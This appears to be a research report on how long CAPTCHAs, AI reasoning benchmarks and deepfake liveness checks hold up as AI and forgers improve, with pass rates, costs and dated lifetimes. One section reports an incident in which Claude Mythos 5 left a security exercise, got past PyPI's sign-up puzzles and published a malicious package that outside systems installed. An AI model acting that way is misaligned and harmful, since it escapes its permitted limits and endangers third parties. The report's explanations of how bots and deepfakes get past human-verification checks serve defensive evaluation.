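| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Clutter made a modest difference. Checking how the puzzles were solved sharply cut every model's success rate and changed the ranking, with Gemini 3.1 Pro overtaking Claude Opus 4.6. On tile restoration, where the visitor puts scrambled tiles back in place, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96.5% to zero. It could work out the finished picture but did not reach it through moves the checker accepted.

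Making the puzzles themselves harder also worked, up to a point. Song and colleagues built difficult versions of five puzzle families. Claude Opus 4.6's average score fell from 98% on the ordinary versions to 62% on the difficult ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79% to 37%.

Checking how the puzzles were solved greatly reduced the models' pass rates, but not to a level that earlier researchers would have called secure. The lowest figure in the last column, 5%, is still five times the 1% standard. The results compare models with one another and not with people, and a checker that rejects odd cursor movements will also reject some people, such as those with a tremor or those who use a keyboard instead of a mouse.

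All of these puzzles are researchers' inventions or imitations. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the tests on 2,095 real websites, grouped into 18 categories and weighted by how often an agent browsing the web would meet each one. A small model that the researchers trained for the purpose beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model they tested, by 9.4 percentage points. This shows that a small, cheap model trained on the right puzzles can compete with a much larger one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than a year old when the study appeared in July 2026, so the result doesn't show that special training still beats the best general models.

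### Two reports from September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Sharif Shamim reported that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game Neal Agarwal had released about a year earlier. OpenAI had released the model four days before Shamim's report. Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026) identifies Shamim as an OpenAI developer and describes levels with warped letters, look-alike photographs of cookies and dogs, and traffic lights.

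Three days later, Dellinger (2026) wrote in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* that solving a CAPTCHA efficiently was the one thing powerful models could not do. He was describing a transcript, released by Anthropic, of a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet by mistake. The model tried to open an account on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and got stuck on the sign-up test. Schneier compared the two stories and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe.

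A fuller account of the PyPI episode reduces the conflict. Dellinger took the episode as proof that machines find squiggly letters hard to read. But according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Claude Mythos 5 read the letters correctly. It struggled with picture puzzles that required finding the odd animal out, and deliberated at length over two nearly identical crocodiles. Even after it learned to choose the right picture, the website kept rejecting it because it reasoned for more than two minutes, by which time its permission to submit had expired. It got through once it worked faster.

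Anthropic's account confirms that Claude Mythos 5 registered and published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed before PyPI removed it within the hour. CAPTCHAs slowed the model but did not keep it out. It had settled on this plan by about its 70th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. CAPTCHAs explain only part of that delay, since the model also spent hundreds of actions looking for an email address and a phone number it could use to register.

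The two reports also describe different models at different times. Anthropic first disclosed the incident on 30 July, so Claude Mythos 5 struggled with crocodiles at least five weeks before GPT-6 Astra was released.

Most of the remaining difference comes from what each setting rewards. Agarwal's game lets players try again. One reader of Schneier's blog could not get past a level about vegetables, and another said he found the answer by trial and error. A model that passes each level 95% of the time would finish all 48 without a mistake only about 8.5% of the time. If it could retry, it would always finish, after about 51 attempts on average. Completing the game therefore shows that the model can pass every level, but not how often it passes a given level on the first try or how long it takes.

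The sign-up page instead counted an answer only if it arrived in time, so a model that solved the puzzle too late got no credit. Best performance is the better measure of whether a puzzle rests on a weakness that AI still has. After September 2026 it is hard to argue that any of the skills in those 48 levels is such a weakness, especially as people fail some of the levels too. Reliability under a time limit matters more to an operator who faces thousands of sign-ups a day, and the evidence on that is less one-sided.

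An agent that takes hours to open one account is no use to a spammer, who needs many, but one account was enough to do the damage in the PyPI case.

### What sellers of bot detection say

Companies that sell these tests have a commercial reason to say the tests still work, and they usually argue that the tests have always relied on more than the puzzle. AI Productivity's *CAPTCHAs Still Catch AI Agents, New Research Finds* reports this argument from Roundtable, which sells bot detection. Roundtable says current systems can still separate agents from people, more by how a visitor behaves over a whole session than by the difficulty of the pictures. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for instance, gives each visitor a risk score based on dozens of behavioural signals.

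HLL's results support the idea that behaviour gives agents away, since checking a few simple features of clicks and drags removed between a third and nearly three quarters of the passes that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had earned with correct answers. Ousat and colleagues' finding that browser agents failed on hCaptcha's hard puzzles supports it too. But Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free models passed most live reCAPTCHA sessions with all of Google's checks in place, so whether behaviour still gives agents away seems to depend on which company runs the checks.

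If the sellers are right, the test now depends less on the puzzle than on cursor movements and browsing history. A website could then keep using a puzzle that every model can solve, which would help to explain why operators leave puzzles in place for years after researchers have broken them. The test would also rely on AI failing to behave naturally rather than failing to understand the puzzle, and nothing in these studies suggests that natural behaviour is harder for AI to learn than understanding.

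### Dates and lifetimes

Open CaptchaWorld, Next-Gen CAPTCHAs and HLL each had a reported machine pass rate above 1% at release, so all three had already expired by the 1% standard. The table instead uses the first report of a model passing at least 80% of the time. For Agarwal's game, which has no published pass rate, it uses the first report of a finished run. The six hardest types are those whose average pass rates were below 20% in *COGNITION*. A dash means that the only figures here are from the month of release.

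| Puzzles | Release | First report of 80% | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld, Select Animal | May 2025 | May 2025 | none |
| Open CaptchaWorld, Bingo | May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months or less |
| Open CaptchaWorld, six hardest types | May 2025 | not by December 2025 | over 6 months |
| *I'm Not a Robot*, all 48 levels | about September 2025 | September 2026 | about 1 year |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | February 2026 | not at release (5.9%) | – |
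| HLL, answer only | June 2026 | June 2026 | none |
| HLL, answer and manner | June 2026 | not at release (45%) | – |

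## How quickly has AI caught up on reasoning puzzles that people find easy?

In May 2023, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara proposed detecting chatbots by asking a single question that people find easy. GPT-4 could answer four of their seven kinds of question perfectly when told to write a short program. AI has taken longer to catch up on harder reasoning puzzles, but less time with each new set. ARC-AGI is a series of such puzzles with hidden test items and scores recorded by date. AI took about five years to catch up with people on the first version, about a year on the second and just over five months on the third.

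### A single question for chatbots

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bot or Human?*, worried that programs posing as customers could tie up all of a bank's or airline's service lines. Picture puzzles don't work in a text conversation, so they looked for questions in plain text. Some asked how often a letter appeared in a string, or how to spell a word after swapping its letters by a given rule, such as one that turned "peach" into "mango". Others asked the visitor to change a row of digits at random three times, with a different result each time, or to count the islands on a small map drawn in symbols. The last three kinds used ASCII art and asked the visitor to find the pictures that contained a cat, for example, turn pictures the right way up, or match a missing piece to its picture.

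Ten people answered ten questions of each kind, with 10 seconds for most questions and 30 for random editing and ASCII art.

| Question | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | GPT-4, writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Swapping letters | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| Random editing | 100% | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| Counting islands | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
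| ASCII art, finding an object | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| ASCII art, turning upright | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ASCII art, missing piece | 94% | 25% | 27% | 0% |

By the 1% standard, GPT-4 had already broken every kind of puzzle except turning ASCII art upright. The letter-counting puzzles could never have met that standard, because the answer was always a number from 10 to 20, so a random guess would be right one time in 11.

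The first four kinds have exact rules, so a few lines of code can answer them. Wang and colleagues had to tell GPT-4 to write the code, and they expected later models to recognise on their own when a question called for it. Their paper also discusses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results with code may be up to about a year newer than the proposal.

They also tried the reverse, asking questions that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as the product of two four-digit numbers. People came within 10% of the correct answer on 2% of the multiplications, and GPT-4 did so on 99%. But this test catches only programs that answer correctly, since one that says "I don't know" looks like a person.

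ASCII art has stayed difficult for AI the longest. In Chong's tests in April 2026, no model read a whole string of letters drawn in typed characters. The 2023 questions used pictures, such as cats, instead of letters, so this result is only a rough guide to how current models would do on them.

Tests made of trick questions in words have held up less well. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, worded to mislead. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9%. With only nine people tested, that 1.8-point gap means little. The site has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model.

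### ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2

ARC-AGI is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. It isn't used to guard websites, but its puzzles, like CAPTCHAs, are designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It also gives a better record of when AI improved than most CAPTCHAs do, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, keeps some puzzles hidden and publishes scores for new models.

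The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version of the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. In one puzzle the grids are 4×4 with a few empty cells, and the examples show that every row and column must contain all four colours, as in a small sudoku. Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can learn the rules in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

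Progress was slow for years and then fast. According to ARC Prize's list of posts, the record was 39% in June 2024, more than four years after release. On 20 December 2024 the foundation announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, a preview version of which scored 75.7% at about $200 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). A wider panel of people averaged 64.2%, though they were tested on the public puzzles. If the first version stopped being valid when AI passed the average person, it stayed valid for about five years. On the stricter comparison with the two best testers, it stayed valid until 2026, when several models scored 97.5% or more.

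Version 2 came out on 24 March 2025. Its designers removed the kinds of puzzle that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of rules, and added puzzles in which several rules interact or symbols carry a meaning. In one, a key at the top shows small shapes in different colours. The solver has to notice that the number of holes in a shape determines its colour, and then colour the larger shapes below to match. The o3 preview that had scored 75.7% on version 1 scored an estimated 4% on version 2, while the average person scored 60%.

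By November 2025, the winner of ARC Prize's contest had reached 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. In December, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, at 37.6%. Chollet and colleagues report that one company's added software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

That company, Poetiq, also announced 75% on Christmas Day, but on the public puzzles. Models tend to score lower on hidden puzzles because public ones can end up in their training data, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) explains. On hidden puzzles, AI was still below the average person in early December. By 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85.0%, according to Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks model scores in a newsletter. He ranked another system above it, so AI had reached that level by April at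 the latest. It therefore took AI between 8 and 13 months to match the average person on version 2. GPT-6 Astra had reached 95% by September.

The 85% mark matters because ARC Prize had offered $700,000 to the first team to reach it while spending no more than about $50 on computing per entry. The 2025 contest winner scored far below 85%, so for a while, whether AI could solve version 2 depended on how much the solver could spend.

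### Version 3: from 0.26% to 99.9% in five months

The third version replaces still pictures with small games on a 64×64 grid. The player gets no rules or stated goal and must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a nine-level maze with guards and moving patrols that the player must learn to fight or avoid. *Schema* (2026) reports 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for the organisers' own tests and 55 are for the competition.

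*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI when the games came out on 25 March 2026. The score depends on how many levels a player finishes and how many moves that takes compared with people playing for the first time, so it is not a pass rate. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets roughly a quarter of the credit for that level, and later levels count for more. A model could therefore finish several easy levels with many extra moves and still score close to zero.

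| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best at release | 0.26% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July–August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports a score of only 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first leading model to finish a whole game in a verified test, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra finished nearly everything. The organisers relaxed the scoring in April, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the effect at about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the rise.

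### Why one model has two scores

A model playing one of these games gets a new request for every move. In the standard set-up, it loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. In the other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, its reasoning carries over between requests, and the software condenses the older parts of a conversation that gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

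The set-up affected scores more than the model's reasoning effort did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the first at its highest effort. On the games solved in both set-ups, runs that kept the reasoning were also about 3.7 times faster and used about half as much text.

The argument for the standard set-up is that it tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its notes alone. But people who play the games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the second set-up is arguably closer to the human test. The dispute began before GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI reported 38.3% for a model that ARC Prize had scored at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that software built for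 the benchmark was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if everyone reported them along with the cost.

In the standard set-up, no model had matched the human baseline on version 3 by early September 2026, so the benchmark was still valid. With the reasoning kept, it no longer was. A security test should be considered invalid from the earlier date, because an attacker will use whichever set-up works best. Here the better set-up also cost less, at $18,817 for the best run against $26,098. An attacker would also ignore Chollet's distinction between general and purpose-built software, so a website would face less restricted attacks than the test that produced the 99.9% score. Anyone who watched only the standard score in August would have seen a fifth of the score GPT-5.6 Sol could reach.

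### How easy are the games for people?

"Humans score 100%" means that at least two people finished each game, not that most people did. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and published the results for the 25 public games. Its figures add up to 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried another did. Nine of 13 finished the maze with the guards.

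A CAPTCHA with a 42% human pass rate would turn away more than half of a website's customers. Version 2 has the same problem, with a human average of 60%. These puzzles need no special knowledge, but some are still hard for people.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

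People are still cheaper than AI models. The best model run cost about $342 for each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. If they finish 42% of attempts, that is about $35 per finished game, or about a tenth of the model's cost per game. Hired people were also cheaper on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs.

### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026 it had become hard to find simple questions that the best models usually get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark released on 24 November. It has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

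Each family's original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. One of the five models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap, so a question could qualify even if the strongest models always got it right. The filter therefore can't show how much models improved between June and November.

| Measure, for the five best of 18 models | Result |
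|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in four tries, by family | 100% |
| Right every time, across tries and variants, by family | 85.8% on average |

Kelly and colleagues stress the last row because a company that lets a model work unsupervised needs it to be right every time. For a security test, the first two rows matter more, because an attacker needs to be right only once. Even a website that required the consistency in the last row would keep out the best models only about one time in seven. It would do better against weaker models, one of which consistently passed only 18.6% of families.

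Problems with seeing accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks these down, with mistakes about position, direction or path making up 31% of the errors and miscounted objects 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

This fits the results of the 2023 questions, where AI first solved the ones a program could work out by rule, while the ones that depended on seeing a shape stayed hard for longer. ARC-AGI's first two versions are more like the rule-based questions. Each cell of a grid holds one of ten exact values, so a model can read the whole puzzle without recognising anything, and only the reasoning is difficult. The benchmarks suggest that a new security test would work better if it relied on seeing rather than reasoning. But the advantage is small, since the best models were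 wrong on no more than 4% of single tries even in a benchmark that is more than half pictures.

### What carries over to security tests

A very low score at release is weak evidence that a test will last. The best model passed Next-Gen CAPTCHAs 5.9% of the time in February 2026, and its designers took this as a sign of strong protection. A month later, scores on ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.26%, and they had barely risen five weeks after that. By September a model had saturated it. The two tests measure different things, but the designers of both chose puzzles because current models failed them, and neither score shows how close the next generation is to solving them.

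ARC-AGI's lifetimes carry over less well to security tests. The benchmark has no attackers in the usual sense. Its contestants accept spending limits, and the foundation keeps most of its test items hidden. A website has to show its puzzles to everyone, including people who collect them to train a program, which should shorten a test's life. On the other hand, few CAPTCHAs attract as much effort from such capable people as ARC-AGI, which had prize money and the attention of every leading AI company.

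Time limits matter as well. ARC Prize's testers spent about ten minutes on each game, and models were allowed to take longer. A sign-up page gives a visitor a couple of minutes at most, and Claude Mythos 5 initially failed at PyPI because it took too long to answer. A model can therefore succeed on a benchmark well before it can pass a similar puzzle on a live page. The limit also rules out puzzles like ARC-AGI-3 as security tests, since few customers would play a game for ten minutes to open an account.

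Unlike a benchmark, a website that used coloured grids as a security test would have to offer an alternative to people who cannot see them. ARC-AGI's dates show when AI learned to solve a kind of puzzle, but a website using that puzzle could lose its protection sooner if attackers got through the alternative or hired people to solve the grids.

### Dates and lifetimes

The expiry point differs between rows because results for ARC-AGI and the 2023 questions are reported differently. In the ARC-AGI-3 rows, a test expires when AI matches the human baseline. In the row for Humanity's First Exam, it expires when AI scores 80% on a single try, as for interactive puzzles.

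| Puzzles | Release | Expiry point | Reached | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single question, four text kinds | May 2023 | 100%, with a program | 2023 or 2024 | under 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | average person (64.2%) | December 2024 | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | average person (60%) | December 2025 to April 2026 | 8–13 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | March 2026 | human baseline | September 2026 | 5 months |
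| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | human baseline | not by early September 2026 (62.7%) | over 5 months |
| Humanity's First Exam | November 2026 | 80% on one try | November 2026 | none |

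## How long do deepfake signs and liveness checks last?

Some signs of a deepfake, an AI-made recording that imitates a real person, stop working within months. In June 2018 researchers announced that people in deepfakes rarely blinked, and by October some deepfakes did blink. Other signs, such as trouble rendering a turned head, have gone more than four years without clear evidence of failure. Checks that ask a caller to perform an action have a mixed record. A newer voice converter beat six published voice tasks about a year after their release. Google's hand-gesture check failed within weeks, though AI played no part in the failure.

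Few deepfake signs have a measured pass rate, so it is hard to date a published break. The closest equivalent is the first public evidence that a sign no longer gives fakes away. A sign's lifetime here runs from the first public advice to look for it to the date of that evidence.

### Missing blinks and extra fingers

Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) explained in *In Ictu Oculi* why faces in early deepfakes kept their eyes open. The programs learned a face from photos, and few photos show closed eyes. A photo taken at a random moment catches a blink about 7.5% of the time, by their estimate, and people rarely post those photos.

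People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, so a real 30-second clip should contain eight or nine blinks. If blinks came at random, about one clip in 5,000 would have none. But people blink only about 4.5 times a minute when they read, and Li and colleagues noted that politicians are probably reading when they are filmed. At that rate, about one real clip in ten would have no blinks, so a lack of blinking was always a weaker sign of a deepfake for the people forgers most like to imitate.

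Li and colleagues also built a program that told closed eyes from open ones almost perfectly in real videos. They made 49 fake videos too, but didn't report how many the program caught.

The University at Albany, where all three worked, publicized the sign, which Lyu called "telltale". A few weeks after the draft went online, the team received anonymous emails linking to fakes whose subjects blinked more normally. Schneier on Security's *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018) quoted a press account of the emails on 26 October, so public evidence against the sign appeared less than five months after the paper. By 2023 generators had fixed the problem, according to the University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023). The paper had made it easy to guess that the fix was to give generators more pictures of closed eyes.

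Malformed hands were a similar sign in still pictures. The image generators of 2022 often drew hands with six fingers or fused ones, and people advised each other to count the fingers. The advice spread through social media and news articles, so it has no clear first date. In March 2023 Midjourney released a version of its generator that drew hands much better, and a normal hand no longer suggested that a picture was real.

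Both signs can still help identify fakes. A six-fingered hand is good evidence of a fake because people still use old generators. But five fingers or a blink isn't evidence that a picture or video is real.

### Why ask for a random action?

Someone watching a finished video can only look for flaws, which the forger has had time to remove. On a live call, the viewer can also make a random request. The forger cannot have prepared the response, so a program has to generate it in real time.

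Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test for phone calls in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*. Their test, D-CAPTCHA, asks the caller to make a sound, such as humming a tune. The response has to sound real, include the requested sound and begin within about a second. It must also be in the voice the caller used before the request. Without that last condition, an impostor could switch off the voice converter, hum the tune in their own voice, and switch it on again.

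A random request alone doesn't stop a live fake, because the impostor is a person who can hear the request and do what it asks while the program transfers the sound or movement to the stolen voice or face. An earlier system called rtCAPTCHA asked callers to read out a random text, but Yasur and colleagues point out that an impostor with a real-time voice converter can do that. Firc and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers got live face swaps past commercial services that checked only for movement.

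The request therefore helps only if the program does the requested action badly. Yasur and colleagues expected this for two main reasons. An attacker can find recordings of the victim talking, but seldom of the victim singing or clapping, so the program has little to train on. The program must also run fast enough for a conversation, which limits its size. They expected the shortage of recordings to last into the near future, but said later programs might not have the same limits.

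### Voice tasks in 2023 and 2024

Yasur and colleagues recorded 20 volunteers speaking normally and doing nine tasks, including singing, coughing, clapping, and talking while a recording played. They then converted the recordings into other people's voices with the best real-time converter they had found. In an earlier test, 41 listeners who knew that some clips were fake accepted that converter's clips as real 46% of the time.

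The full system correctly sorted 91% to 100% of responses, depending on the task. The best existing detector got 71% right on ordinary speech. Most of the gain probably came from checking that the caller had done the task in the same voice, rather than from the fakes sounding worse. Of the five detectors tested, the one that did best on ordinary speech did worse on all nine tasks than on ordinary speech.

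A year later, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *PITCH*. They recorded 100 people doing 20 voice tasks and converted each recording into the voices of the other 99 people, producing 1.6 million fakes. They scored each recording on whether the task was audible, how many words were missing and how natural it sounded.

Mittal and colleagues mainly measure AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. On ordinary speech the AUC was 56.0%, so the fakes were almost indistinguishable from real speech. On the ten best tasks it averaged 88.7%, but they picked those ten by their scores on the same recordings, which makes the average slightly too high.

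A newer converter than the one in the D-CAPTCHA study beat six of the tasks that had worked a year earlier.

| Task in the 2023 study | AUC for the nearest tasks in *PITCH* |
|---|---|
| Clapping | 51% |
| Coughing | 54% |
| Imitating an accent | 57% |
| Changing speed | 55% (slow), 67% (fast) |
| Changing volume | 62% (loud), 71% (soft) |
| Singing | 70% |
| Speaking with emotion | 82% |
| Talking over a recording | 85–98% |
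| Humming a tune | not tested |

Clapping, coughing and speaking slowly exposed fakes no better than ordinary speech did. The comparison is rough because Mittal and colleagues did not check whether the voice stayed the same, and much of the detection in 2023 relied on that check. Still, the first six rows cover two thirds of the original tasks, and those tasks lost most of their value for detecting fakes in about 13 months.

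The ten tasks that passed in *PITCH* include whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and saying foreign words. They also exposed fakes from two other voice converters, with an AUC of about 88%, but both were older than the main one, and one was the converter from the 2023 study. *PITCH* did not test commercial voice-cloning services. By early December 2026, no one had published a defeat of these tasks as clear as the one *PITCH* reported against D-CAPTCHA, but that is weak evidence that they still work, because voice cloning has had almost three years to improve.

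Mittal and colleagues argue that there will always be some voice task that deepfakes cannot do, because the programs do not simulate the throat and mouth. But the converter that learned to clap, cough and sing didn't simulate them either. It only had to produce a convincing sound, and that may be enough for whispering too.

Listeners working alone judged 72.6% of a difficult set of recordings correctly. When they could see a program's verdict and change their answers, they reached 79.4%. Letting the program overrule them when it was more confident raised accuracy to 84.5%, still below the 87.7% the program reached alone. The case for keeping a person in charge is that a wrongly rejected call can't be recovered the way an email can from a spam folder.

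### Turning the head and covering the face

In August 2022, *DF-Captcha* proposed asking a suspicious video caller to turn their head to an oblique angle, press on their nose or turn all the way around. Earlier sources may have given the same advice, so the turned head could have lasted slightly longer as a sign than this date implies.

Two months later Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) posted *GOTCHA*, which they revised until May 2024. They filmed 47 people performing eight actions and used three programs to make fakes in which nearly every person impersonated every other. People who rated a sample of the videos separated fakes from genuine recordings with an AUC of 88.6%, and the researchers' own scoring program reached 80.1%. Two existing deepfake detectors scored 50.0% and 53.7%, little or no better than guessing. Both had been trained on ordinary fakes, which don't contain the flaws that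 these actions cause.

The scoring program rated each action from 0 to 100% by how badly it damaged the fakes. The average was 13.0% with no action, 26.5% with head movement, the lowest of the eight actions, and 91.4% with a hand over the face. In most of the hand videos, the hand vanished behind the false face. Only 6% to 11% of the fakes showed the hand well enough to count as completing the task.

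The result for head movement is weaker evidence against the 2022 advice than it looks. Mittal, Hegde and Memon counted the task as complete once the head had turned more than 10 degrees in each of four directions, while *DF-Captcha* had called for much larger turns. They also found that a face model trained only on footage of someone looking left did badly when the person looked right or up, while one trained on every direction coped with all of them. A turned head is therefore more likely to expose a fake of a private individual, who has few side views online, than a fake of a celebrity.

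The first warning about hand-based tests came from the same study. A fake built from abundant footage, with more training, got through several of the actions with few visible flaws and held up best on those that covered the face. Mittal, Hegde and Memon responded by requiring four actions in a row. By the fourth, people and the scoring program both rated the improved fake as close to 90% degraded, though the test included only ten impersonated people. They acknowledged that a better program might handle every action, but were reassured by the resilience of CAPTCHAs. That comparison is less reassuring than they intended, because programs have defeated text, picture and audio CAPTCHAs.

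### The 2026 re-test

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, October 2026) tested gestures against two current face-swap tools in live sessions. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 as someone else. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order. A detector that had not been trained on either tool's output scored the video.

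The table gives the AUC for single gestures. One tool needs a model trained on the victim's face, and the other works from a few photographs.

| Gesture | Tool with a trained model | Tool using photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Changing expression | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Turning or leaning | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Covering part of the face | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Two actions at once | 93.2% | 86.7% |

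Against the tool using photographs, covering the face made the fake harder to detect than holding still, by seven points (plausible range about 2 to 18). This is the only difference from holding still in the table that chance cannot easily explain. Firc and colleagues had turned on a feature that keeps hands visible by leaving them out of the swapped area, but they didn't repeat the test without it, so they couldn't show that it was the cause. With eight comparisons and six volunteers, one odd result could also be luck.

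Still, it fits the trend since *GOTCHA*. Fakes in that study usually failed because the hand disappeared. In 2026, every session that Firc and colleagues kept had completed its gestures, although they discarded sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many. A fake once needed a lot of footage of the victim to hold up when the face was covered, while the photograph tool used four pictures per person.

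A hand across the face can still expose a fake, since an AUC of 84% is well above chance. But this detector did no better with the hand than with a face holding still, and the 2026 study didn't measure whether a person watching the call would notice anything. The evidence for turning the head is inconclusive. Its scores are higher than those for holding still against both tools, but the ranges for the difference include zero. The head turn therefore counts as unbroken, though its value isn't firmly established.

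Whole sessions gave better results than single gestures. Averaging over all the gestures in a session raised the AUC from 87.8% to 98.8%. But this compares two seconds of stillness with a much longer stretch of movement, so some of the improvement may come from having more video to average. A longer recording of someone sitting still would have shown how much.

Firc and colleagues also found that impostors took a median of one second longer to complete a gesture. Timing alone gave an AUC of 73.2% per session, and it worked best when the gesture covered the face, where the visual evidence was poor. But part of the delay is the time the computer needs to create and send the fake. Faster computers and programs will shorten it, so timing checks won't stay valid indefinitely either.

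Their complete system accepted 2 of 72 fake sessions and rejected 4 of 36 genuine ones. With so few sessions, the true share of fakes accepted could plausibly be as high as 10%. The rejections may be the bigger practical problem, because if one session in 1,000 were an attack, a bank using the system would turn away about 111 genuine customers for every attempted attack.

### Google's hand-gesture check

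In June 2026 Google began a limited test of a reCAPTCHA that asks visitors to turn on their camera and make a gesture, such as a wave. Software locates 21 points on the hand. According to Google's *Hand gesture verification* page, last updated on 11 June 2026, the company deletes the video after the check and never links it to the visitor's identity (Google, 2026).

By 29 June, the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua had reported that a stock photo could fool the check. A few days later, Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* confirmed that testers had passed with a still picture, without a live person or AI. Nobody published a pass rate. The check was still a trial, so Google may have changed it since, but as of early December the company does not appear to have announced a fix or a withdrawal.

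Trade press described the check as a liveness check, as in Biometric Update's headline *Google brings liveness detection to anti-bot verification*, although Google does not call it biometric authentication. Either way, it was supposed to show that a real hand was moving in front of the camera, so a photograph of a hand should fail.

A test can fail because AI improves, as the missing blink did, or because it never verified what it claimed to. One way to tell which happened is to ask whether the same attack would have worked years earlier. A still picture would have passed Google's hand check in 2006 as easily as in 2026, so when the check was defeated shows how quickly people looked for a flaw, not how fast AI improved. Google could repair the check by making it reject still pictures, and it would then depend on whether programs can produce a convincing moving hand. That kind of repair is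 not possible once programs have learned the skill a test relies on.

Some attacks exploit both kinds of failure. The attacks in the 2026 face-swap study needed a program good enough to imitate a face and a service that accepts video without verifying that it came from a camera.

Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that visitors who cannot make the gesture, or who fail the check, get the older picture and audio puzzles. Even a repaired check would therefore be no stronger than those puzzles.

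### What the standards cover

In a presentation attack, an impostor holds a photograph, a mask or a screen in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, the software receives a video signal that never came through the lens. A system can look for the edge of a screen or the texture of a mask, but an injected video has neither, so the system has to check whether the signal came from a real camera.

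The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, describes how to test for presentation attacks. It defines two error rates, the share of attacks a system accepts as genuine and the share of genuine people it rejects. Firc and colleagues reported their results using these rates but noted that the standard does not cover injected video. A company can therefore have a good test report under the standard without any evidence about injected video, which most real-time face swaps rely on.

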